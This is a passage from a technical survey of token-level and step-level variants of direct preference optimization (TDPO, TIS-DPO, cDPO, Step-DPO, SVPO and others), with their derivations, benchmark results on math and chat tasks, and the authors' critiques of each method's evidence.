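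$$Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,z) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(z \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

In DPO, the normalizing term $Z$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. At the token level, $Z$ depends on the state, and two responses are in different states once they differ by a single token. This leaves a separate unknown term at almost every position.

Advantages get around this. Each token's advantage equals its reward plus the change in $V$ that it causes. When these are added up along a response, the intermediate values of $V$ cancel, and the sum is the total reward minus $V(x)$, which is the same for both responses. The Bradley–Terry probability therefore depends only on the difference between the two summed advantages. And since $V$ is an average of $Q$, it contains the same $\beta \log Z(s)$, which drops out of $Q - V$:

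$$A_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_t,y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)$$

Added up over a response, the log-ratios give DPO's implicit reward. The KL terms add up to what Zeng and colleagues call the sequential KL divergence, $K = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t))$. This is the forward KL, so it is large when the policy gives little probability to tokens that the reference model would often write. With $K_w$ for the chosen response and $K_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

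$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO1}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \beta(K_l - K_w)\big)\big]$$

In the example from the first section, beta was 0.1 and the margin was 0.5. If the sequential KL is 2 on the chosen response and 6 on the rejected one, TDPO1 subtracts 0.4 from the margin, leaving 0.1. The gradient weight rises from 0.38 to 0.48, so TDPO1 treats the pair as less well learned than DPO does. Some of the larger update moves the policy back towards the reference model along the rejected response.

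TDPO1 has an awkward side effect. $K_w$ raises the margin, so training can reduce the loss by drifting further from the reference model on the chosen response. Zeng and colleagues therefore also propose TDPO2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TDPO2}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_w - \hat r_l - \alpha\beta\,(K_l - \mathrm{sg}(K_w))\big)\big]$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, keeps the value of $K_w$ in the loss but blocks its gradient. The factor $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the margin in the example is 0.3. Neither the stop-gradient nor $\alpha$ follows from the derivation.

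### What TDPO's experiments found

Zeng and colleagues first tested TDPO on film reviews from IMDb. GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter OpenAI model from 2019, continued each review, and a sentiment classifier gave higher rewards to positive text. Under ordinary DPO, sequential KL grew much faster on rejected reviews than on chosen ones, which is the imbalance the new term is meant to correct. For a given amount of KL, both TDPO losses produced more reward than DPO. High values of $\alpha$ made the reward hard to optimize, and the team settled on 0.5.

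They then trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues. Accuracy in the table is agreement with the chosen responses in the test set, and entropy measures variety across 25 sampled answers to each prompt.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with forward KL instead of reverse | 54.71 | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43 | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08 | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33 | 4.915 |

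Most of the gain in variety comes from TDPO1, the loss derived from the theory, while almost all of the gain in accuracy comes from the two unproved adjustments in TDPO2. The entropy figures are also hard to interpret without one for the reference model, because a policy that had barely changed from that model might also have high entropy.

GPT-4 also preferred TDPO2's answers to those of DPO and PPO more often than not on MT-bench. But both models tested were already small when the paper appeared in 2024, and one was five years old, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether the extra term helps a model of 7 billion parameters or more.

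### DPO already implies token rewards

At almost the same moment, a Stanford group that included DPO's first author reached a different conclusion from a similar starting point. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, also treat writing as a series of decisions, but they don't assume that the reference model finishes the response. Their ideal policy is the best one for the whole remaining text, with the KL penalty included. Writing $V^*$ for the value of a state under that policy, they get

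$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Over a whole response, every $V^*$ cancels except the one for the prompt. Both responses share that term, so it drops out when they are compared, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. TDPO's KL term therefore comes from its choice of a one-token-ahead objective and isn't required for moving from responses to tokens.

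By the same equation, each token in a DPO-trained model has a reward equal to beta times its log-ratio. The Stanford group prove that these rewards can represent any token-level reward function, up to shifts that leave the best policy unchanged. So the complaint that DPO ignores tokens is only partly fair. After training on many pairs, tokens that appear mainly in rejected responses should have low rewards.

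There is little evidence on whether this happens in practice. The group trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Reddit summaries, took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the job from entry-level to management. The token rewards identified both errors and changed little elsewhere. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a few hand-picked examples, and the group calls for larger studies.

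They also explain why chosen responses often become less likely under DPO. The log-ratio averaged over text from the reference model equals minus the forward KL, so it falls as the policy moves away from that model. Developers usually fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses typical of its text, so their implicit rewards should fall too. TDPO1 adds the forward KL back at every position, in effect scoring each token by its log-ratio minus the average log-ratio at that position.

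### Giving each token a weight

Several methods attack credit assignment more directly. They keep DPO's log-ratios but multiply each one by a weight:

$$m = \beta \sum_t w_t^{w} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,t} \mid s_t)} - \beta \sum_t w_t^{l} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,t} \mid s_t)}$$

Here $m$ replaces the usual DPO margin. If every weight is 1, the method is standard DPO. The methods differ mainly in how they find the weights without asking anyone to label tokens.

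TIS-DPO, developed by Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua and Apple, weights each token by comparing its probability under two models. One model is trained on the preference pairs and the other on the same pairs with the labels swapped. A token that is much more probable under the first model is probably a good one. Its weight is the ratio of the first probability to the second in a chosen response and the inverse in a rejected one, so a token that is twice as probable under the first model gets a weight of 2 or 0.5, respectively. The method clips the log of the ratio to between −0.5 and 1.5.

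Liu and colleagues reported that after they trained Llama 2 7B with TIS-DPO on a safety dataset from Peking University, a safety classifier judged 96.7% of its answers to harmful requests safe, compared with 74.4% for DPO and 75.9% for TDPO. Helpfulness scores hardly changed. TIS-DPO also includes a weighted version of TDPO's KL term, but removing it lowered the safety figure only to 95.3%, so the token weights account for nearly all of the gain. The method requires two extra DPO runs before the main one. A version that needs less compute uses one model with contrasting prompts ("You are a harmless Assistant" and its opposite), but it gave little or no improvement on the original data.

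It is less clear that the weights work by finding the right tokens. Clipping limits the weights to 4.5 in chosen responses and 1.6 in rejected ones, so the method also shifts emphasis towards raising the probability of chosen responses as a whole. Setting all the weights to 1 brought the safety figure back down to 74.9%, but this removes both effects at once. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response would separate them. The comparison with TDPO is also doubtful, because eight of the ten figures given for TDPO on Llama 2 exactly match those for the prompt-based version of TIS-DPO, which may be a copying error.

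### Critical tokens in mathematics

Mathematics offers better evidence about individual tokens because anyone can check the final answer. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the point in a wrong solution after which the model has little or no chance of reaching the right answer. Their method, cDPO, comes from Tencent AI Lab and Tsinghua.

"Critical Tokens Matter" examines wrong solutions by Llama-3-8B, using 64 continuations generated from every token. The critical token is the first one from which no continuation reaches the right answer, provided that fewer than 5% succeed from any later token. Such a token appeared in all 100 solutions to problems from MATH (competition problems) and in 99 of 100 from GSM8K (school word problems). In one solution the critical token was "owed", and replacing it with "paid" made a correct answer much more likely.

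The critical token differed from the error humans labelled in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH ones, and in MATH it more often came before the error than after it. When Lin and colleagues made the model write a different token there, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and over 90% of problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. Part of this recovery follows from the definition, since the critical token is the first from which all 64 continuations fail. Still, it shows that one early token can matter more than the visible mistake.

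Generating 64 continuations per token is far too expensive for a training set. cDPO instead fine-tunes one model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, and combines their probabilities, $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$, into a score:

$$s_t \propto \frac{P^{+}(y_t \mid s_{<t})^2}{P^{-}(y_t \mid s_{<t})}$$

where $s_{<t}$ is the text before the token. A low score marks a token that is typical of wrong solutions. Tokens in the rejected solution get the weight $1 - s_t$, and tokens in the chosen solution keep a weight of 1. By the team's estimate, this takes 0.002% as many passes through the model as the continuations would on GSM8K.

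Unlike DPO, cDPO mostly avoids penalizing the correct steps in a rejected solution. During training on GSM8K, the probability of correct solutions fell under DPO and rose under cDPO.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 67.0 | 30.1 |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 70.1 | 30.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 71.3 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then TDPO | 71.7 | 30.8 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 29.4 |
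| RPO | 75.4 | 32.3 |
| cDPO | 77.2 | 33.4 |

The scores are averages over Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. TDPO again scores very close to DPO. RPO, which adds a fine-tuning term for the correct solution to the DPO loss, achieves most of cDPO's improvement over DPO without distinguishing between tokens. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, cDPO's lead over RPO on the 500 MATH problems is 0.2 points, or one problem. Lin and colleagues also gave cDPO twice the learning rate of the other methods to make up for its smaller weights. Since only the rejected side has smaller weights, this may also have strengthened the push towards correct solutions.

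### Choosing tokens with an earlier DPO run

If a DPO-trained model already contains token rewards, it can supply the weights for a second round of training. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a small model. The method, SePO, doesn't count as a Chinese variant here because researchers at the University of Manchester led the work, though a co-author was at the Chinese company Baidu.

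SePO trains a small oracle model with DPO and scores every token in the dataset by the oracle's log-ratio. It keeps the 30% of tokens with the highest scores in each chosen response and the 30% with the lowest scores in each rejected one. The larger policy model then trains on only these tokens, with a loss similar to SimPO's. A 410-million-parameter oracle was enough to select tokens for a model nearly 17 times its size.

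On Llama 2 13B, SePO won 15.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, against 14.7% for SimPO and 13.5% for DPO. It did worse in mathematics and coding, where it had the best score in only 40% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that skipping tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning. It is unclear whether leaving tokens out explains the gains in chat, because on Llama 2 7B the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose until SePO used about half the tokens, then stayed level as it used more.

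The best evidence for selecting tokens comes from training on poor data. Training Llama 2 13B on the old Helpful and Harmless pairs with DPO or SimPO made it slightly worse on Arena-Hard, while SePO improved it from 12.0% to 13.6%. Ignoring most tokens seems to protect a strong model from imitating weak examples.

*TGDPO* keeps every token but adjusts each token's weight. The weight is $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ for a token in a chosen response and $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ for one in a rejected response, where $\hat r_t$ is the token's reward from an earlier DPO run. The paper counts as Chinese because its first author is at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and its senior author is at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

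TGDPO's derivation is looser than DPO's. The $Z$ terms don't cancel, and TGDPO drops them on the grounds that they don't depend on the policy. This is harmless for a single pair, because adding a constant to the margin doesn't change which direction raises it. It does matter across a dataset, because each pair has its own constant, which affects the pair's weight in training.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and training pairs ranked by one of two automatic judges, TGDPO had a win rate of 34.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 30.4% for DPO, and 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 41.7%. More surprisingly, when training continued until the loss stopped falling, DPO dropped to 17.9% on Arena-Hard and SimPO to 2.4%, while TGDPO stayed at 34.3%. A method that doesn't need careful early stopping would be useful even if its peak scores were no higher.

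The token rewards may not be the reason, though, since TGDPO's scores barely changed when the rewards came from a much weaker DPO model. As printed, the formula also gives weights very close to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.1, a token with a log-ratio of 1 gets a weight of 1.05, and the best results used a $\beta$ ten times smaller.

### The missing token preference

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, based mainly at the Hanoi University of Science and Technology, raise a more basic objection in *TokenRatio* (ICML 2026). They argue that TDPO and TIS-DPO still begin with a Bradley–Terry model of whole responses. Each method spreads one response-level label over many positions, and neither defines what it would mean to prefer one token to another. A policy could therefore fit the labels well and still choose badly at a given point in the text.

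Their alternative, TBPO, does define a token preference. At each position $t$, it assumes that the $t$-th token of the chosen response, in its context, beats the $t$-th token of the rejected response in its own context:

$$p = \sigma\big(S(s_t^w, y_{w,t}) - S(s_t^l, y_{l,t})\big)$$

Here $S$ is either the $Q$ value or the advantage. A correction accounts for the difference between the two contexts, and the comparison stops at the end of the shorter response.

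The description of the earlier methods is accurate, but the objection also applies to TBPO in a different form, because nobody judged its token pairs either. TBPO assumes its token preferences, even though the tenth word of one answer may have nothing to do with the tenth word of another. cDPO is better justified on this point because it defines a critical token by what happens when a model continues from there.

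The paper is also useful because it re-tests competing methods. Nguyen and colleagues trained two models with each method and tested them on six standard benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TIS-DPO | 59.66 | 66.82 |
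| TBPO, better version | 60.95 | 70.50 |

TDPO has a lower average score than DPO on Mistral and a higher one on the other model. The deficit on Mistral comes entirely from GSM8K, where TDPO scored 28.65 and DPO scored 34.87. The standard errors of the individual scores imply an error of roughly half a point in each average, so TIS-DPO's small leads over DPO could be noise. These errors account only for the choice of test questions, and scores from a second training run might differ by more.

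Nguyen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune the others well. The benchmarks also measure general ability more than safety, where TIS-DPO reported its big gains. Their test of variety is harder to dismiss in TDPO's case, because variety was its main selling point. On 100 prompts, TDPO behaved much like DPO, and its samples were more alike than those of the fine-tuned starting model. TIS-DPO's samples were the most alike.

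### Token rewards for reinforcement learning

Token log-ratios may be more useful outside the DPO loss. PPO can use a reward at every token, but in most open-source versions of RLHF the reward model scores only the finished response. Every earlier token gets only the KL penalty, so PPO has to estimate which of several hundred tokens contributed to the score.

*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) introduces Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). The work comes mainly from Peking University, with co-authors at Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Illinois. They first train a model with DPO on the preference pairs. They then run PPO on a policy that writes new responses, rewarding each token with the DPO model's log-ratio.

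The equation from the Stanford group shows why this can help. The token rewards in a response add up to its DPO implicit reward, so the ranking of finished responses doesn't change. Each token's reward also includes the change in $V^*$, which gives the policy immediate feedback on whether the token improved its prospects. In theory, RTO should therefore learn faster towards the same goal, and the results are consistent with this. RTO matched PPO with an eighth of the data, kept improving after PPO had levelled off, and finished 7.5 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 ahead on Arena-Hard.

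For reasoning, the same idea can replace a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and normally needs a label for every step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that a model trained only on whether final answers are right can also score the steps, provided that its reward takes DPO's form, beta times a log-ratio. A step's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. If three steps have log-ratios of 1, 2 and −6 and beta is 0.1, their rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.6, and the third step probably contains the error.

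With less than 1/38 of the training data, this implicit process reward model outperformed a strong Math-Shepherd-style baseline on MATH. Math-Shepherd estimates step labels by sampling many continuations, and adding those labels to the implicit model brought no further improvement. One version of the loss doesn't need preference pairs and still worked with a single response per problem.

In 2025, Cui and colleagues at Tsinghua University and partner institutions introduced PRIME, which uses these rewards in reinforcement learning. The policy generates a group of solutions to each problem, and a checker marks the final answers. These marks are used to train the implicit reward model, which then scores every token. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME combines the token rewards with the final marks and compares each solution with the average of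 the others in its group. Another survey, *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), says PRIME went beyond earlier work by using the rewards to update the policy, since the earlier model had only evaluated finished solutions.

Dense rewards can be exploited because any process reward model makes mistakes. If training adds up the rewards for all future steps, a policy can learn to write steps that score higher than they deserve. PURE, a competing method in the first of these surveys, credits a solution with only its lowest step reward to prevent this. PRIME keeps the sum but continues to train the reward model on the policy's latest answers, so the policy has less time to exploit a mistaken reward.

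## Step-level variants for mathematical reasoning

Token rewards are hard to check because nobody can say with much confidence whether a single word in a solution deserved credit. Reasoning steps are easier to check. Most mathematical solutions break into a handful of steps, and a person or a strong model can usually tell whether each one follows from those before it. In June and July 2024, three Chinese groups published methods that build preference pairs from steps. All three start from the observation that a wrong solution often contains correct steps before its first error.

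### The first-error argument

Suppose a problem reads: Mia picks 3 bags of 5 apples, Ben picks 4 less than a dozen, and they sell all the apples for 2 dollars each. How much do they earn? A model answers in five steps:

1. Mia picks 3 × 5 = 15 apples.
2. A dozen is 12.
3. Ben picks 4 × (12 − 4) = 32 apples.
4. Together they have 15 + 32 = 47 apples.
5. They earn 47 × 2 = 94 dollars.

Ben actually picks 12 − 4 = 8 apples, so the right answer is 46 dollars. This example is invented, but *Step-Controlled DPO* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows a model misreading a school word problem in the same way.

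DPO pairs this solution with a correct one and lowers the probability of every token in it, including those in steps 1 and 2, which contain no mistake. Steps 4 and 5 do correct arithmetic on a wrong number, so if lowering their probability teaches the model anything, it teaches it not to add 15 and 32 correctly. The table shows which steps of the wrong solution each method makes less probable, assuming Step-Controlled DPO starts its comparison after step 2.

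| Step in the wrong solution | DPO | Step-DPO | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 × 5 = 15 | lowered | untouched | untouched |
| 2. A dozen is 12 | lowered | untouched | untouched |
| 3. 4 × (12 − 4) = 32 | lowered | lowered | lowered |
| 4. 15 + 32 = 47 | lowered | untouched | lowered |
| 5. 47 × 2 = 94 | lowered | untouched | lowered |

If every step has 20 tokens, DPO lowers the probability of 100 tokens, Step-Controlled DPO of 60, and Step-DPO of 20. Even Step-DPO lowers the probability of the harmless words "Ben picks" along with that of the misreading.

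Much of the penalty on correct steps in rejected solutions should cancel out over many pairs, because correct steps also occur in chosen solutions. If both solutions in a pair begin with the same text, the penalty on that text cancels exactly. A solution's log-probability is the log-probability of its opening plus that of the rest given the opening, and DPO subtracts one solution's log-probability from the other's, so the term for a shared opening drops out.

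A step-level method can therefore use the ordinary DPO loss, provided that its pairs share a correct beginning or that this beginning is moved into the prompt. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) similarly criticizes Step-DPO for resembling a way of constructing data more than a new loss.

Researchers are still developing new methods in response to DPO's all-or-nothing labels. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, object that a solution with one arithmetic slip gets the same label as a hopeless one. Their method, developed at Stanford, has a language model grade each solution as a whole. A sound solution with a small slip scores about 0.5 and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2. They report that this combines well with step-level supervision because the two address different failures.

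### Step-DPO

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, make the narrowest possible comparison. The work comes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus and the company SmartMore. Given a problem $x$ and the correct steps $s_{<k}$ before the first error, the loss compares a correct next step $s_w$ with the incorrect one $s_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l \mid x, s_{<k})}\right)\right]$$

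In the apple problem, $s_{<k}$ is steps 1 and 2, $s_l$ is the misreading, and $s_w$ might be "Ben picks 12 − 4 = 8 apples."

Most of the work lies in finding such pairs, which takes three stages:

1. **Error collection.** The starting model solves problems with known answers, following a prompt that makes it number its steps. The researchers keep the solutions that end in a wrong answer.
2. **Localisation.** GPT-4 or a person checks the steps in order and stops at the first mistake. That step becomes the rejected one.
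3. **Rectification.** The starting model continues several times from the last correct step. The researchers keep the continuations that reach the right answer and take the first step of one of them as the chosen step. Since a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning, GPT-4 or a person may also check the chosen step.

GPT-4 therefore only marks solutions and never writes corrections. Lai and colleagues argue that a step written by GPT-4 is improbable under the model being trained, which makes its probability hard to raise. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model that scored 54.8% on MATH. Training with GPT-4's corrections raised the score to 55.1%, and training with the model's own steps raised it to 55.8%. The difference between the two methods is 35 problems out of 5,000, which supports the argument but doesn't settle it.

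The finished dataset has about 10,000 pairs. For the largest models, training on it takes only about 300 updates, and it improved every model in the main experiments on MATH:

| Starting model | Before | After Step-DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-RL (7B) | 51.7 | 53.2 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base, fine-tuned (7B) | 52.9 | 54.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 54.8 | 55.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen1.5-32B, fine-tuned | 54.9 | 56.9 | 2.0 |
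| Qwen2-57B-A14B, fine-tuned | 54.6 | 56.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-70B, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 59.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2-72B, fine-tuned | 61.7 | 64.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 | 70.8 | 1.4 |

The larger models tended to gain more, and Lai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had left more of these models' ability unused. The last row fits this explanation, because Alibaba had already given Qwen2-72B-Instruct further training, and it gained less than half as much as the fine-tuned model of the same size.

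A second experiment, unlike the first, isolated the effect of comparing steps by training DPO and Step-DPO on 5,000 examples each. Step-DPO beat DPO by 0.8 points on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model (55.8% to 55.0%) and by 1.6 points on the 72-billion-parameter model (64.1% to 62.5%). With the full 10,000 pairs, Step-DPO's score stayed the same on the smaller model and rose another 0.6 points on the larger one.

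The results on harder competitions are mixed. On Odyssey-MATH, Step-DPO raised the scores of both 72-billion-parameter models by about three points. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the fine-tuned model rose from one correct answer out of 30 to three, but Qwen2-72B-Instruct fell from five to four. Lai and colleagues describe the competition results as a significant improvement, although a difference of one or two AIME problems could easily be chance.

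Prompting had a larger effect than any of this training. Qwen2-72B-Instruct's published MATH score was 59.7%, but with Lai and colleagues' prompt it scored 69.4% before any Step-DPO training. Comparing scores across step-level papers is therefore nearly useless, and only comparisons within one paper are very informative.

### Making errors to order

Step-DPO involves locating errors in wrong solutions. Step-Controlled DPO, from another laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, instead starts with a correct solution and makes the model go wrong from a chosen point. This avoids the need to locate the error, because the steps that the two solutions share are known to be correct.

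The method does this by raising the sampling temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability across possible tokens. At a temperature of 1, the model picks tokens with the probabilities it has calculated, and at higher temperatures it picks unlikely tokens more often. If one token has a 90% chance and the only alternative has 10%, a temperature of 1.4 raises the alternative's chance to about 17%.

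Lu and colleagues cut a correct solution at a random step and let the model continue from there. They start at a temperature of 1.1 and raise it by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. They repeat this until a continuation ends in a wrong answer. Starting at a high temperature produced garbled text, which is useless for teaching a model to reason.

The chosen text is the rest of the original solution, and the rejected text is the rest of the wrong one. In the apple problem, a cut after step 2 would give the pair in the earlier table. But a wrong final answer shows only that there is an error somewhere after the cut. If the cut came after step 1, the loss would also lower the probability of the correct statement that a dozen is 12.

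The method also assumes that every step is correct in a solution that reaches the right answer. Lu and colleagues checked 87 such solutions and found errors in 2 of the 369 steps, so the assumption looks safe for these datasets. They mix the new pairs with ordinary pairs of whole solutions, which they think teach the general form of an answer. Part of the training therefore still penalizes wrong solutions from beginning to end.

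Extra pairs might help whatever they contain, so the team also ran DPO with about as many pairs as Step-Controlled DPO used, some 30,000. These are the MATH scores for three versions of Mistral-7B:

| Starting model | Fine-tuned | DPO, fewer pairs | DPO, equal pairs | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by the team | 43.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
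| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 39.3 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 43.3 |

Step-Controlled DPO leads DPO trained on equal data by 2.0, 0.3 and 2.2 points. The 2.2-point lead on MathCoder-Mistral-7B overstates the benefit, because extra pairs of whole solutions made DPO worse on that model. The lead over DPO trained on fewer pairs is 0.4 points. In a repeat of the experiment with a 20-billion-parameter model, Step-Controlled DPO scored 58.1% on MATH and equal-data DPO scored 57.5%. The gap was wider, at 4.4 points, on a set of Chinese school problems.

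Lu and colleagues also coloured the tokens of several wrong solutions by their implicit rewards. The colouring highlighted the mistake "4 × (12 − 4)" in one of them after Step-Controlled DPO, but not after DPO. They describe darker shading as higher reward, which would mean that training had rewarded the mistake, so the scale is presumably reversed. The examples are suggestive, but there are only a few and the team chose them.

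### Labels from repeated attempts

A model can also estimate the quality of a step by trying to finish the solution from there. Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, made this a standard source of step labels. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the label for step $i$ is the share of $N$ continuations that reach the correct answer $a^*$:

$$\text{label}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

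In the apple problem, six of eight continuations might succeed after step 2 and none after step 3. The drop in success rate from 0.75 to 0 locates the error at step 3 without GPT-4. But with 32 solutions per problem, five steps per solution and eight continuations per step, a single problem requires sampling 1,280 continuations.

The label measures the chance of success, which isn't quite the same as correctness. A valid step towards a needlessly difficult method may get a low label, and a mistake that the model usually goes on to correct may get a high one.

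### Tree search and a value model

*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces SVPO, a method from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab that samples solutions with Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. Each branch of the tree is a partial solution. The search repeatedly follows promising or little-explored branches and adds possible next steps. It scores a right final answer 1, a wrong one −1 and an unfinished attempt 0, then passes the score back up the tree. A step's value is the average of the scores passed back through it.

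If four finished attempts include the step "12 − 4 = 8" and three succeed, that step's value is 0.5. If four include the misreading and all fail, its value is −1. The two steps follow the same opening, so they form a preference pair.

SVPO also adds a value model, a single extra layer on the policy that predicts these values. Let $m$ be the usual DPO margin between the two steps and $v$ the difference between their predicted values. The loss is

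$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SVPO}} = -\log \sigma(m) + \max(0,\ \gamma - v) + \big(m - \mathrm{sg}(v)\big)^2$$

The first term applies DPO to steps. The second trains the value layer to separate the values of the two steps by at least $\gamma$. The third pulls the DPO margin towards the value difference, with a stop-gradient so that this term doesn't update the value layer. DPO alone would keep widening the margin, but here a very large margin raises the third term by more than it lowers the first.

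Chen and colleagues published SVPO in Findings of EMNLP in November 2024. Their main experiment used DeepSeekMath-Base-7B with a Python interpreter for the arithmetic. On MATH, the model scored 56.9% after fine-tuning, 57.1% after DPO on whole solutions and 59.5% after SVPO. Without the loss term that links the policy to the value model, SVPO scored 58.3%, so that term and the step pairs each account for about half of the lead over DPO.

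The value layer is more useful after training. The score rose to 64.4% when the model generated five versions of each next step and the value layer picked one, and to 67.2% when the search kept three partial solutions at a time. This takes several times as much computation per answer. AlphaMath, an earlier method from the same team, reached 62.8% and 66.3% with the same kind of search, so SVPO itself adds around one point.

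The team also measured how well the policy's implicit reward could rank pairs of steps. It did very well on training data but poorly on test data, while the value layer was steadier. This is a reason for caution about using a DPO-trained model to judge steps, at least when it was trained on only a small dataset.

### Weighting every step

Full-Step-DPO comes from Nanyang Technological University, Shopee and SEA Group, all in Singapore, so it isn't a Chinese variant under this report's rule. It is still the foreign method most closely related to Step-DPO, and its experiments include a useful retest.

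Xu and colleagues argue that Step-DPO wastes information by training on one step and ignoring the others. They score all the steps with a process reward model and give each step's gradient a weight. With $r_i$ as the score of step $i$, between 0 and 1, the weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(chosen)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected)}$$

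The loss gives more weight to good steps in the chosen solution and to bad steps in the rejected one. Suppose the scores in the apple solution are 0.9 for steps 1 and 2 and 0.1 for the rest. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, steps 1 and 2 each get a weight of 0.15 and the others 0.23. Each correct step therefore still receives about two thirds of the wrong step's penalty, whereas Step-DPO does not penalize the correct steps before the error.

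The weights also sum to one, whereas DPO in effect gives every step a weight of one. A ten-step solution therefore gets the same total weight as a five-step one. This normalization alone could make training more stable, and the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the scores.

To train the scorer, the team simplified Math-Shepherd. They labelled every step of a correct solution 1 and every step of a wrong solution 0, without sampling any continuations. This repeats the mistake they attribute to DPO, but a common correct step appears in both kinds of solution, so it should get a middling score. In their tests, adding continuations changed accuracy by no more than about a point, while the computation needed for sampling grew quickly.

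| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base, fine-tuned | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

For the lower two rows, the team tested the models that Lai and colleagues had released. The scores were about a point lower than published, but the gains of 1.2 and 1.0 points match exactly. Step-DPO did less well on the upper two models, raising one score by 0.7 points and lowering the other by 0.8. The team trained those models on the published pairs, whose steps other models had written, so the weaker results are consistent with Lai and colleagues' argument for self-generated steps.

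The DPO column is harder to believe. Lai and colleagues started from the same Qwen2 model and reached 55.0% with DPO, so a collapse to 20.0% probably reflects the settings or the preference pairs more than the method.

### A margin for each pair of steps

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPPD*, work at the video company Kuaishou and Renmin University in Beijing. They let the model build a tree of its own solutions, with two possible continuations at each point, and score every step with an existing process reward model. Two steps form a pair only if their scores differ by more than 0.5. The scores then return in the loss as a margin that the policy must exceed:

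$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPPD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(m - \gamma(V_w - V_l)\big)\big]$$

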